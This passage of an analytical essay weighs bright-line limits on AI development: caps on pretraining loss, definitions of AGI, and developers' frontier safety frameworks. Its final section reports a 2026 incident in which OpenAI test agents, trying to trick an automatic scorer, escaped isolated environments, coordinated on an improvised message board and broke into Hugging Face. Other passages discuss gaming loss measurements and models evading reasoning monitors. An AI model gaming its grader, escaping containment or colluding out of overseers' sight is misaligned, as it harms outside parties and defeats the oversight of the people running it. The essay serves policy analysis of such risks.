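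Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the new rate at four to ten times the old one, depending on how it fits the trend. With 0.022 as the old rate, the notice from 0.76 would be about three to eight months.

The fast rate may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. A new pretrained model arrived in about March 2026, when the line bends, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements. Pachocki expects the opposite and thinks another burst of advances in pretraining is possible as soon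 as 2027.

Part of the bend could come from how loss was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a fairly small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord points out that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some reassurance about the code. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and the choice of text hardly affected his results.

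Anthropic's figures are weaker evidence of a sudden change. The losses 机器之心 lists for the company's released models fell by about 0.025 a year from February 2025 to April 2026, and at a broadly similar rate from then until Claude Fable 5.2, the best released model, which had a loss of 0.237. 机器之心 describes the curve as much steeper in 2026, but it looks clearly steeper only when three unreleased models are included, the latest of which had a loss of 0.225. Mixing released and unreleased models exaggerates the speed of improvement, because an unreleased model appears on the chart months earlier than it would have as a release. METR left OpenAI's internal model out of its fit. It concluded that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

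Indices that combine many benchmarks show no matching acceleration in 2026. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, so benchmark scores can rise while the loss barely changes. If they are right, the same drop in loss can come with different gains in ability, and a loss limit of 0.70 does not correspond to any fixed level of danger.

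### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own pretraining losses, praised Pachocki's openness and called loss an excellent research tool. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

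**Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning**, which comes afterward. Kaplan compared OpenAI's pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The table applies an illustrative cap that bars developers from building a model with a loss below 0.89.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Under a cap at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
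| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The cap stops GPT-4.5 but allows o3, which scores 12 points higher. Any cap between 0.876 and 0.902 would have the same effect. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

These examples come from a period that favors Kaplan's argument. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress had to come from other sources. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its index nearly doubled in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Since early 2026 both loss and ability have been improving, and a cap would probably have held back more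 progress than in the earlier period.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models. A cap might slow progress less than this, because developers would put more money and talent into methods it didn't restrict.

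**A developer can easily make a model's loss look worse.** Suppose a developer altered a model so that it gave every correct token 6% less probability and moved the difference to a symbol that never appears in the test. The loss would rise by −ln 0.94, or about 0.06, enough to take a model from 0.70 back to 0.76. The developer could then reverse the change by blocking that symbol.

An inspector would probably notice something so crude. Kaplan's examples are harder to object to because each could have an innocent explanation. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, and a different schedule could leave the loss higher without making the model worse after reinforcement learning. They could also train towards additional goals, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model was trained on. Customers do not pay for low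 loss, so a developer loses nothing by letting it rise. But to lower its score on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could easily sabotage its score on a particular data set, but considers loss harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. This seems right for accidental distortion and for the usual problem with benchmarks, which is that developers want their models to look good. It is less convincing for a cap, which gives developers a reason to make their models look less capable.

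A cap could make training riskier because developers would have a reason to build smaller pretrained models and train them with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training strengthens the bad behaviour, and the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese account of the article, also reports this argument.

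Kaplan's evidence that stronger pretraining helps comes from four models that went through the later stages of training at the same time. Those with larger and stronger pretrained bases got better (lower) scores in an automated alignment audit, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested. The scores also do not test his claim directly, which would require comparing two equally capable models, one with a strong base and the other with a weaker base and more reinforcement learning.

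OpenAI worries that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this, and acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He replies that monitoring models will also improve, and that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unlimited would be more dangerous on balance. The companies disagree about which kind of training is harder to supervise, and four audit scores are far too few to settle the question.

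### Comparing laboratories

A common limit on loss requires figures measured on the same scale, and the published ones are not. Each company tests its models on its own code, and the companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225, while OpenAI's best is 0.732, but because of these differences the gap does not mean that Anthropic is far ahead.

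Loss per token depends partly on how the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, splits each word. If one company's tokeniser treats "chocolate" as a single token and its model gives that token a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. If another company's tokeniser splits the word in two and its model gives each half a probability of 50%, the whole word still has a probability of 25%, but the average loss per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would treat Anthropic's models as much closer to the threshold.

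A simple remedy for this problem is to add up the loss over a whole text and divide by the number of characters. Ivanov made this kind of adjustment to compare models from different developers. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan considers the slopes of the two companies' curves comparable even though the values are not. But shorter tokens shrink the slope along with the loss, so it is safer to compare percentage changes.

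Different test texts are a harder problem, because source code is more predictable than a novel, and a company's own code is more predictable to a model that has trained on similar code. An independent body could write or collect a secret test text and test every company's models on it. Under a cap, training on the test text, as developers sometimes do with benchmarks, would lower a model's loss and bring it closer to the limit, so developers would have no reason to do it. But they would have a reason to leave similar material out of training, which could be difficult to detect.

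### Using loss alongside other measures

Defenders of loss mostly accept these criticisms but still want to use it. Mowshowitz writes that loss leaves out at least half the picture and is hard to regulate because tokenisers and data differ, but he still thinks it is highly useful. He argues that tracking how loss changes between models in the same family is enough at first. He also quotes Cotra, who calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around", and another METR employee who, speaking personally, considers it much better than compute alone because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

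A good argument for using loss instead of compute is that a loss threshold stays equally strict when training becomes more efficient. If Anthropic had halved the compute it needed for a given model, a compute threshold would have become twice as lenient. Several imperfect measures are clearly better than none for tracking progress, but a limit that can stop a company's work has to meet a higher standard, because the company will look for the measure's weakest point.

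Mowshowitz had complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred capability tests without naming a concrete alternative. Kaplan's article named several four days later. He would keep loss as an early warning and add three things to track:

- overall capability after all training, using an index such as Epoch AI's;
- the ability to evade monitoring, using tests designed for the purpose;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it.

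Outside evaluators with employee-like access would test internal models. Kaplan also links the measures to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period before a company uses a newly trained model in its capabilities research.

Combining measures would fix the problem in the o3 example. Suppose developers had to stop at a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145, whichever came first. The rule would stop GPT-4.5 because of its loss and o3 because of its score, and would allow GPT-4o and o1. A developer that inflated its loss would still face the limit on the capability score. There would be more false alarms, since a model would need to cross only one limit. If a model had to cross both, the rule would stop neither GPT-4.5 nor o3, and developers could evade it by manipulating whichever measure was easier.

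The additional measures are also available later. A company can know the loss before it starts reinforcement learning, but it can calculate the capability score only when the model is nearly finished and staff could already be using it. Kaplan gives no cut-offs for any of the measures, so his proposal is even further from a bright line than Pachocki's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use a pause in pretraining to look for better training methods. Stein-Perlman considers this a flaw in any limit on models, including one based on capability scores. If the pause ended or someone stole the accumulated methods, ability could suddenly jump well past the old limit. He would rather cap the compute available for research or delay the use of new models.

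## Artificial general intelligence as a threshold, and the objections

Compute and pretraining loss are only proxies for general ability, so an alternative is to limit general ability itself. The best-known version would require developers to stop before building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.

Part of the rule's appeal is that the public can easily understand what it would forbid, because OpenAI and other companies openly say they are trying to build AGI. The rule would also cover dangers that separate thresholds for pathogens and hacking would miss because nobody had thought of them. Human ability is also an obvious place to draw a line, which could make it a focal point for agreement even though AI improves gradually.

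These advantages shrink once somebody has to write the rule down. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, says that 100 AI experts would probably give 100 related but different definitions of AGI.

### What an exact rule would need

If a treaty banned any system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks", an inspector would have to know which tasks and which humans count. A model might write better contracts than the average adult but worse ones than the average lawyer. "Most" could mean 51% of tasks or 95%. The treaty would also have to specify whether the model may use a search engine, how many attempts it gets, and whether it has to work unsupervised.

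The word "before" is also a difficulty, because a developer whose tests detect an AGI has already built one. The warning threshold therefore has to be lower, and the drafters need a scale on which to place it.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and her co-authors reviewed nine existing definitions of artificial general intelligence and proposed a scale. They rate a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard.

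| Level | Standard on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Above the lowest level, "Levels of AGI" compares a system only with people who have the relevant skill, which for writing in English means adults who are literate and fluent in the language. A system need not do physical work, but it should be able to learn new skills. It qualifies for a level once it demonstrates the required ability, even if nobody deploys it. As of September 2023, the paper rated the leading chatbots as Emerging because they were Competent at only a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding.

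A treaty could ban Competent AGI, the level that "Levels of AGI" describes as the closest match for many older definitions of AGI. But the paper provides no list of tasks and leaves open what share of them a system must pass. It says the share is likely to be very high but below 100%, since people have gaps in their abilities too.

The authors say testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding several tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. This test is sensible for research, but under a ban, a developer could stay legal by leaving a few ordinary weaknesses unfixed. The scale also has only one level for everything beyond human ability, so it would be little help with the limits on superintelligence that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

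### A score over ten domains

The most exact attempt so far, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper adapts tests for people to ten domains, each worth ten points, so that a total of 100% means AGI.

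| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

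Both models scored zero on storing memories, which means neither could keep learning from experience the way a new employee does. Hendrycks and his co-authors called this perhaps the most significant bottleneck. In October 2025, they thought a model was unlikely to score 100% within a year.

Unlike most definitions of AGI, this one has a measure and a cut-off, but assessors could still disagree. It describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and it relies on people to do the grading themselves and publish their own estimates. This makes the test harder to train for, but a treaty would have to appoint a single grader. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of several families of definitions, also notes that this one leaves open whether performing when prompted is enough.

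The total also depends on the weights. The authors chose equal weights to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. If storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to about 51%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each, it would rise to 74%. A 60% threshold would therefore stop GPT-5 under one defensible set of weights and allow it under two others.

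A threshold below 100% would also need a large buffer. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and if a developer could make another jump of that size between two tests, the threshold would have to be 70% or lower to catch a system before it reached 100%.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sets the threshold at systems that combine high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (a broad and adaptable range) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). His definition of full AGI requires all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He argues that this combination makes people effective and would allow machines to replace them entirely. A system with only one or two of the properties, such as a program that excels only at predicting the shapes of proteins, does not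 cross the threshold.

This definition reflects the fear behind the rule better than a test score does, because it separates tools from replacements. But autonomy depends heavily on the software around the model. Morris and her co-authors treat it as a separate choice that designers make for each use, on a scale from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent. The same weights could therefore move from below Aguirre's line to above it when only the surrounding software changes. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* quotes the instructions for a coding agent whose users can turn off all requests for human approval with one setting. A usable version of the definition would have to judge each model in the most autonomous setup that anyone could readily give it.

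Aguirre does not propose numerical levels for the three properties. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), he writes that definitions of prohibited development should be "as crisp as possible", with practical verification and enforcement. His main tool for this is control of computing hardware, because regulators can count and audit it. The definition describes what he wants to prevent, but the measurable limits would be on compute, which has the weaknesses of any proxy.

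### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, a definition of AGI had legal consequences. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

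The charter's wording was too vague for a contract with so much money at stake. Willison quotes a press report that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test is not a bright line, despite the dollar figure, because "ability to generate" refers to future profits, which an accountant can only forecast.

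It would also make a poor safety threshold. As Hendrycks and his co-authors point out, the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. A company could give away a very dangerous model and earn nothing from it.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. According to OpenAI's announcement (2025), limits on training compute would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration. The companies therefore chose a numerical limit they could check for the period before a declaration, even though they had agreed to use a panel.

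Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. No panel had to rule on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

### Objection: nobody agrees on a definition

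- P1: An exact ban on AGI needs a single definition.
- P2: Experts disagree about the definition, partly because they value different abilities, and no experiment can settle what people should value.
- Conclusion: An exact ban would impose one group's values on everybody else.

The chatbots of 2023 illustrate the second premise. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that such systems were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics, tasks and languages. Morris and her co-authors rated them as Emerging, three levels below the one they think best matches OpenAI's charter. Hendrycks and his co-authors later gave GPT-4 a score of 27%. These researchers could have agreed about every answer the chatbots gave and still disagreed about whether the chatbots were AGIs.

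The best reply is that the parties to a treaty can choose a definition. Many countries set legal adulthood at 18 without settling when people become mature. Once the parties have chosen, some disputes can be resolved. For example, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies the ten-domain test to the claim that AI already matches a well-educated adult, and finds that the systems of 2025 do not pass.

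This reply mostly succeeds, but it makes the rule less appealing. "No system may score above 70% on this test" is harder to campaign for than "stop before AGI", and supporters who had a different idea of AGI may find they have banned the wrong systems.

### Objection: an average hides gaps and peaks

- P1: An AI system can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.
- P2: In an average, high scores make up for low ones.
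- P3: The harm a system can do depends on particular abilities.
- Conclusion: A single AGI score can hide both missing abilities and dangerous ones.

GPT-5's scores across the ten domains were uneven. It had full marks in mathematics but only four points out of ten for visual processing and none for storing memories. AI agents were still uneven in 2026, when OpenAI's agents passed most checks on training runs but failed most complex coding tasks that involved running trained models.

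The total also leaves out some areas where a model may be especially strong. The mathematics domain ends at calculus, so a model that could also solve research problems would score no higher. Hacking and persuasion are not among the ten domains.

Suppose somebody designed a different ten-domain test that did include them, with 100% meaning the standard of top specialists. Two invented systems get these scores:

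| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 69% | 100% |
| Persuasion | 69% | 100% |
| Perception | 69% | 0% |
| Each of the other seven | 69% | 70% |
| **Average** | **69%** | **69%** |

System B could probably do much more harm, since breaking into computers and writing persuasive messages don't require recognising pictures. Yet any cut-off on the average treats the two systems the same, stopping both at 65% and neither at 70%.

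Critics of the 2025 score have focused on how it treats missing abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging because it assumes that excellence in one domain can compensate for the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. It earns nine points for its speed, but he doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it cannot retain anything new.

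Both criticisms are reasonable if the aim is to decide what deserves the name AGI, but the obvious fix makes the threshold worse for safety. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives System A 69% and System B zero. Requiring at least 65% in every domain has the same result. Either rule would stop System A, whose abilities are even, and allow System B, the expert hacker.

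Defenders can reply that a treaty doesn't have to use a single number. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves warn that the total score can mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. A treaty could then set a separate cut-off for each dangerous ability, and a cut-off of 90% for hacking or persuasion would stop System B and allow System A. This solves the problem, but the treaty would then consist of ordinary capability thresholds, and the AGI score would add little.

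### Objection: the danger can come first

- P1: A system needs only the abilities for one route to catastrophe in order to be dangerous.
- P2: Some of these routes require much less than the full range of human abilities.
- Conclusion: A system can be dangerous before it is an AGI, so a ban that begins at AGI may begin too late.

Karl von Wendt made this argument in *Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022). His example is an AI with superhuman skill in strategy and persuasion that manipulates people into a nuclear war, though it may be unable to recognise images or control a robot. He adds that a system with human-level general problem-solving would already far exceed people in memory, speed and access to data. On this view, AGI in the sense of "equal to a human at everything" would never exist, because a system would exceed people in many respects before it matched them in the last one.

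Supporters of AGI definitions largely accept the point. Hendrycks and his co-authors list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which can engineer new pathogens, and "Self-Sustaining AI", which can acquire resources and defend its own existence. Morris and her co-authors worry about a system that masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Aguirre's definition has a similar gap, since a model that only answers questions has little autonomy but could still help a novice make a weapon.

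An AGI threshold could still be a useful backstop against dangers that nobody had predicted, while lower thresholds would cover the known ones. Morris and her co-authors expect many existential risks to emerge mainly at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels, where a system might deceive its operators to pursue the wrong goal. If they are right, a ban on Competent AGI would leave some margin before those risks emerge. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) instead calls for a debate about whether to place the most dangerous capabilities off limits, which doesn't require defining AGI.

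Von Wendt suggested looking for other properties that make a system dangerous, such as how opaque it is, how well it models the world, and whether it knows that it is part of that world and that people could switch it off. These may be closer to the source of the danger, but he offered no way to measure them. A commenter on his post doubted that human-level ability is always dangerous, since an AI that only predicted what a skilled person would do next and then did it might keep behaving like a person. An AGI threshold could therefore be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others.

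### Objection: a pass does not show how the model passed

- P1: Testers can give a model only a small sample of the tasks that people do.
- P2: A model can pass them through memorised answers or methods that work only on those tasks.
- Conclusion: A pass does not show that the model has general ability.

Some people once thought that a computer would need progress towards AGI to beat the world chess champion. Yudkowsky writes in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that when IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without methods that generalise. He expects this to keep happening, because the first impressive tasks that AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. A threshold based on such tasks would therefore be crossed too early.

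Tests designed for people have a related weakness. Psychologists can infer a lot from a short test because human abilities tend to be correlated, but this may not be true of a machine's abilities. Morris and her co-authors warn that traditional intelligence tests may not measure the same thing in computers as in people.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe workarounds that can be mistaken for general ability. A model that cannot store memories may reread a very long record of its work, and a model that recalls facts unreliably may look them up. They consider these workarounds brittle and doubt that rereading can support tasks that last for days or weeks.

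The best reply is that a safety rule need not depend on how a model succeeds. A break-in does the same damage whether the model understood the target or followed a memorised recipe, and somebody misusing a model will readily give it a search engine. Morris and her co-authors adopt the principle that definitions should concern capabilities, not processes. The rule should depend on whether the success carries over to new cases, which testers can check by rewording questions or writing new ones, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend.

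This reply is stronger for narrow abilities than for AGI. A hacking test can closely resemble the feared attack, while a test of AGI has to support a conclusion about thousands of untested tasks. That conclusion depends heavily on whether the model learned a general method.

### Objection: there is no fire alarm

- P1: People often fail to act on a danger until a signal assures them that everyone else sees it too.
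- P2: Every sign that AGI is near will be open to dispute, until somebody has actually built it.
- Conclusion: No event before AGI will be widely accepted as the signal to stop.

Yudkowsky's essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10%. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people not wanting to look foolish by panicking. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it solves this problem because everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it and that leaving is acceptable.

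Yudkowsky argues that the signs of approaching AGI will be ambiguous. Experts have been poor at recognising how close a breakthrough is, even their own. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky also recalls asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. He predicted that even in the last years before AGI, sceptics would point out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and people still disagree about what that implies.

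Events in 2026 mostly support him. After a rogue OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two members of Congress introduced a bill to ensure that large AI companies can shut down their models. But when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress, reporters asked him little about the attack, which Mowshowitz found odd in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). Similarly, in the dispute over replication, people argued about definitions while companies kept deploying their models.

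The best reply starts from Yudkowsky's own account of fire alarms, which work because people install them in advance and practise leaving the building when they ring. A commenter on his essay suggested that a fairly arbitrary advance in AI could serve as the alarm if people had been trained to respond to it. A bright-line threshold is an attempt to build such an alarm, and it could work even though its cut-off is arbitrary and the evidence behind it is imperfect. Yudkowsky was mainly criticising the plan to wait for an unspecified future sign, whereas a bright-line threshold specifies what to measure and what happens when the threshold is crossed.

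A warning that people ignore is worse than none, though. In the comments on *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, its author argues that each red line companies cross without consequence weakens the next one. Someone, evidently von Wendt, replies that murders do not prove criminal law useless. But police and courts enforce criminal law, and both commenters agree that red lines need enforcement above all.

### Objection: the people who decide have a stake in the answer

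- P1: Whether a system counts as AGI can be worth billions of dollars to the company that built it.
- P2: That company has the best access to the evidence and often makes the decision.
- Conclusion: Its verdict may follow its interests more closely than the facts.

Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, since a declaration could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. Under a rule that halts development at AGI, the developer would instead have an incentive to delay the declaration for as long as possible.

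An independent panel is the natural remedy, and OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to one, but it was to verify AGI only after OpenAI had declared it. That protected Microsoft from a false declaration. Under a halt, such a panel would be useless, because a developer that wanted to continue would never declare that it had reached the threshold. A panel for a safety threshold would need the power to start an inquiry itself and access to models before their release. The rules would also have to prevent the parties from abolishing it by agreement, which is how OpenAI and Microsoft ended their clause once it no longer suited them.

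### Which objections apply to other thresholds

Disagreement over definitions is mainly a problem for AGI. People also argue about what counts as replication, but they can settle most of that by listing the stages, whereas they can always dispute which tasks belong on a list for AGI. The objection that AI could become dangerous before reaching the threshold is also specific to AGI and other thresholds on general ability. A threshold for helping novices make pathogens is defined by the harm, so it can be set at the wrong level but will still be relevant to that harm.

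The problem with averages affects any measure that combines many abilities, including Epoch AI's capability index, which Kaplan would track alongside pretraining loss. Two models with the same index score could differ as much as Systems A and B.

The remaining objections apply to every bright line based on tests. A model can pass a replication test in a way that would fail outside the laboratory, a company can dispute any result that would stop its work, and developers have a stake in all of their own thresholds. These problems remain but are smaller when a narrower capability replaces "AGI", because the test can be closer to the harm and leaves less to argue about.

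Narrower thresholds lose the protection against unforeseen dangers that made "stop before AGI" attractive. One compromise would be to use a general score to trigger something milder than a halt. For example, if a model gained ten points on a broad test, its developer would have to let outsiders search it for dangerous abilities before training continued. The weighting of the score and the exact definition of AGI would then matter much less, because a mistake would delay the developer by some weeks of testing instead of stopping the work.

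## What developers did when models reached their own thresholds

Developers have set thresholds much narrower than AGI for their own models, and some models have now reached them. A company whose model reaches a threshold must accept the consequence it promised or explain why that consequence does not apply, so companies' responses since 2025 show how firm the thresholds were.

### How the frameworks link thresholds to safeguards

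A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches a given capability. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has used tiers of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs, such as ASL-3), with stricter tiers for more dangerous models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds", internal councils review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

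METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that all three companies' policies have at some point set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Under OpenAI's policy, which has the plainest wording, the company must "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this clause would let OpenAI end the halt just by writing down the safeguards, although another clause requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

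OpenAI has weakened its promises about releasing models. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but since April 2025 has been willing to release High models with safeguards, and to consider releasing a Critical one if a rival had already released something similar. The actual clause about rivals is narrower. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible for an escape clause, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

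### A study of twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers divided the criteria between them for a first round of scoring, and two others then reviewed every score for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

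Companies scored lowest on the part of the assessment that covers thresholds and how much risk they accept. The median was 17%, and the highest score was OpenAI's 28%. A company that combined everyone's best practices would have scored only 39% on this part, compared with 75% on governance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

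The researchers mainly complain that vague, discretionary language makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which could encourage vaguer language because a vague promise is harder to violate.

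The marks are best read as a judgement on the documents. SaferAI's benchmark was deliberately aspirational, and the researchers assessed whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, so a company could score well with an exact threshold set far too high. The researchers also did not check whether companies kept their promises, which became clear only when models reached the thresholds.

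### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. The agents got out of their isolated test environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

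The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

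The investigators took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI limited what they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at that one week. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI for that.

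No capability threshold gave a warning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged the company was not monitoring the prototype because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later described a different model, Astra, as its first at the Critical level, so it apparently never classified the prototype as Critical. Yet the prototype's agents had found previously unknown flaws and used them against a real company without human direction. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was not one of the "hardened" targets its threshold refers to, or that no agent could have done this alone.

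If the second argument is right, the test conditions were too narrow. OpenAI writes that pooling their work made the agents far more capable than any one of them was alone. A threshold for hacking should therefore specify how many agents take part in the test and whether they can communicate.

### Astra and the Critical threshold for hacking

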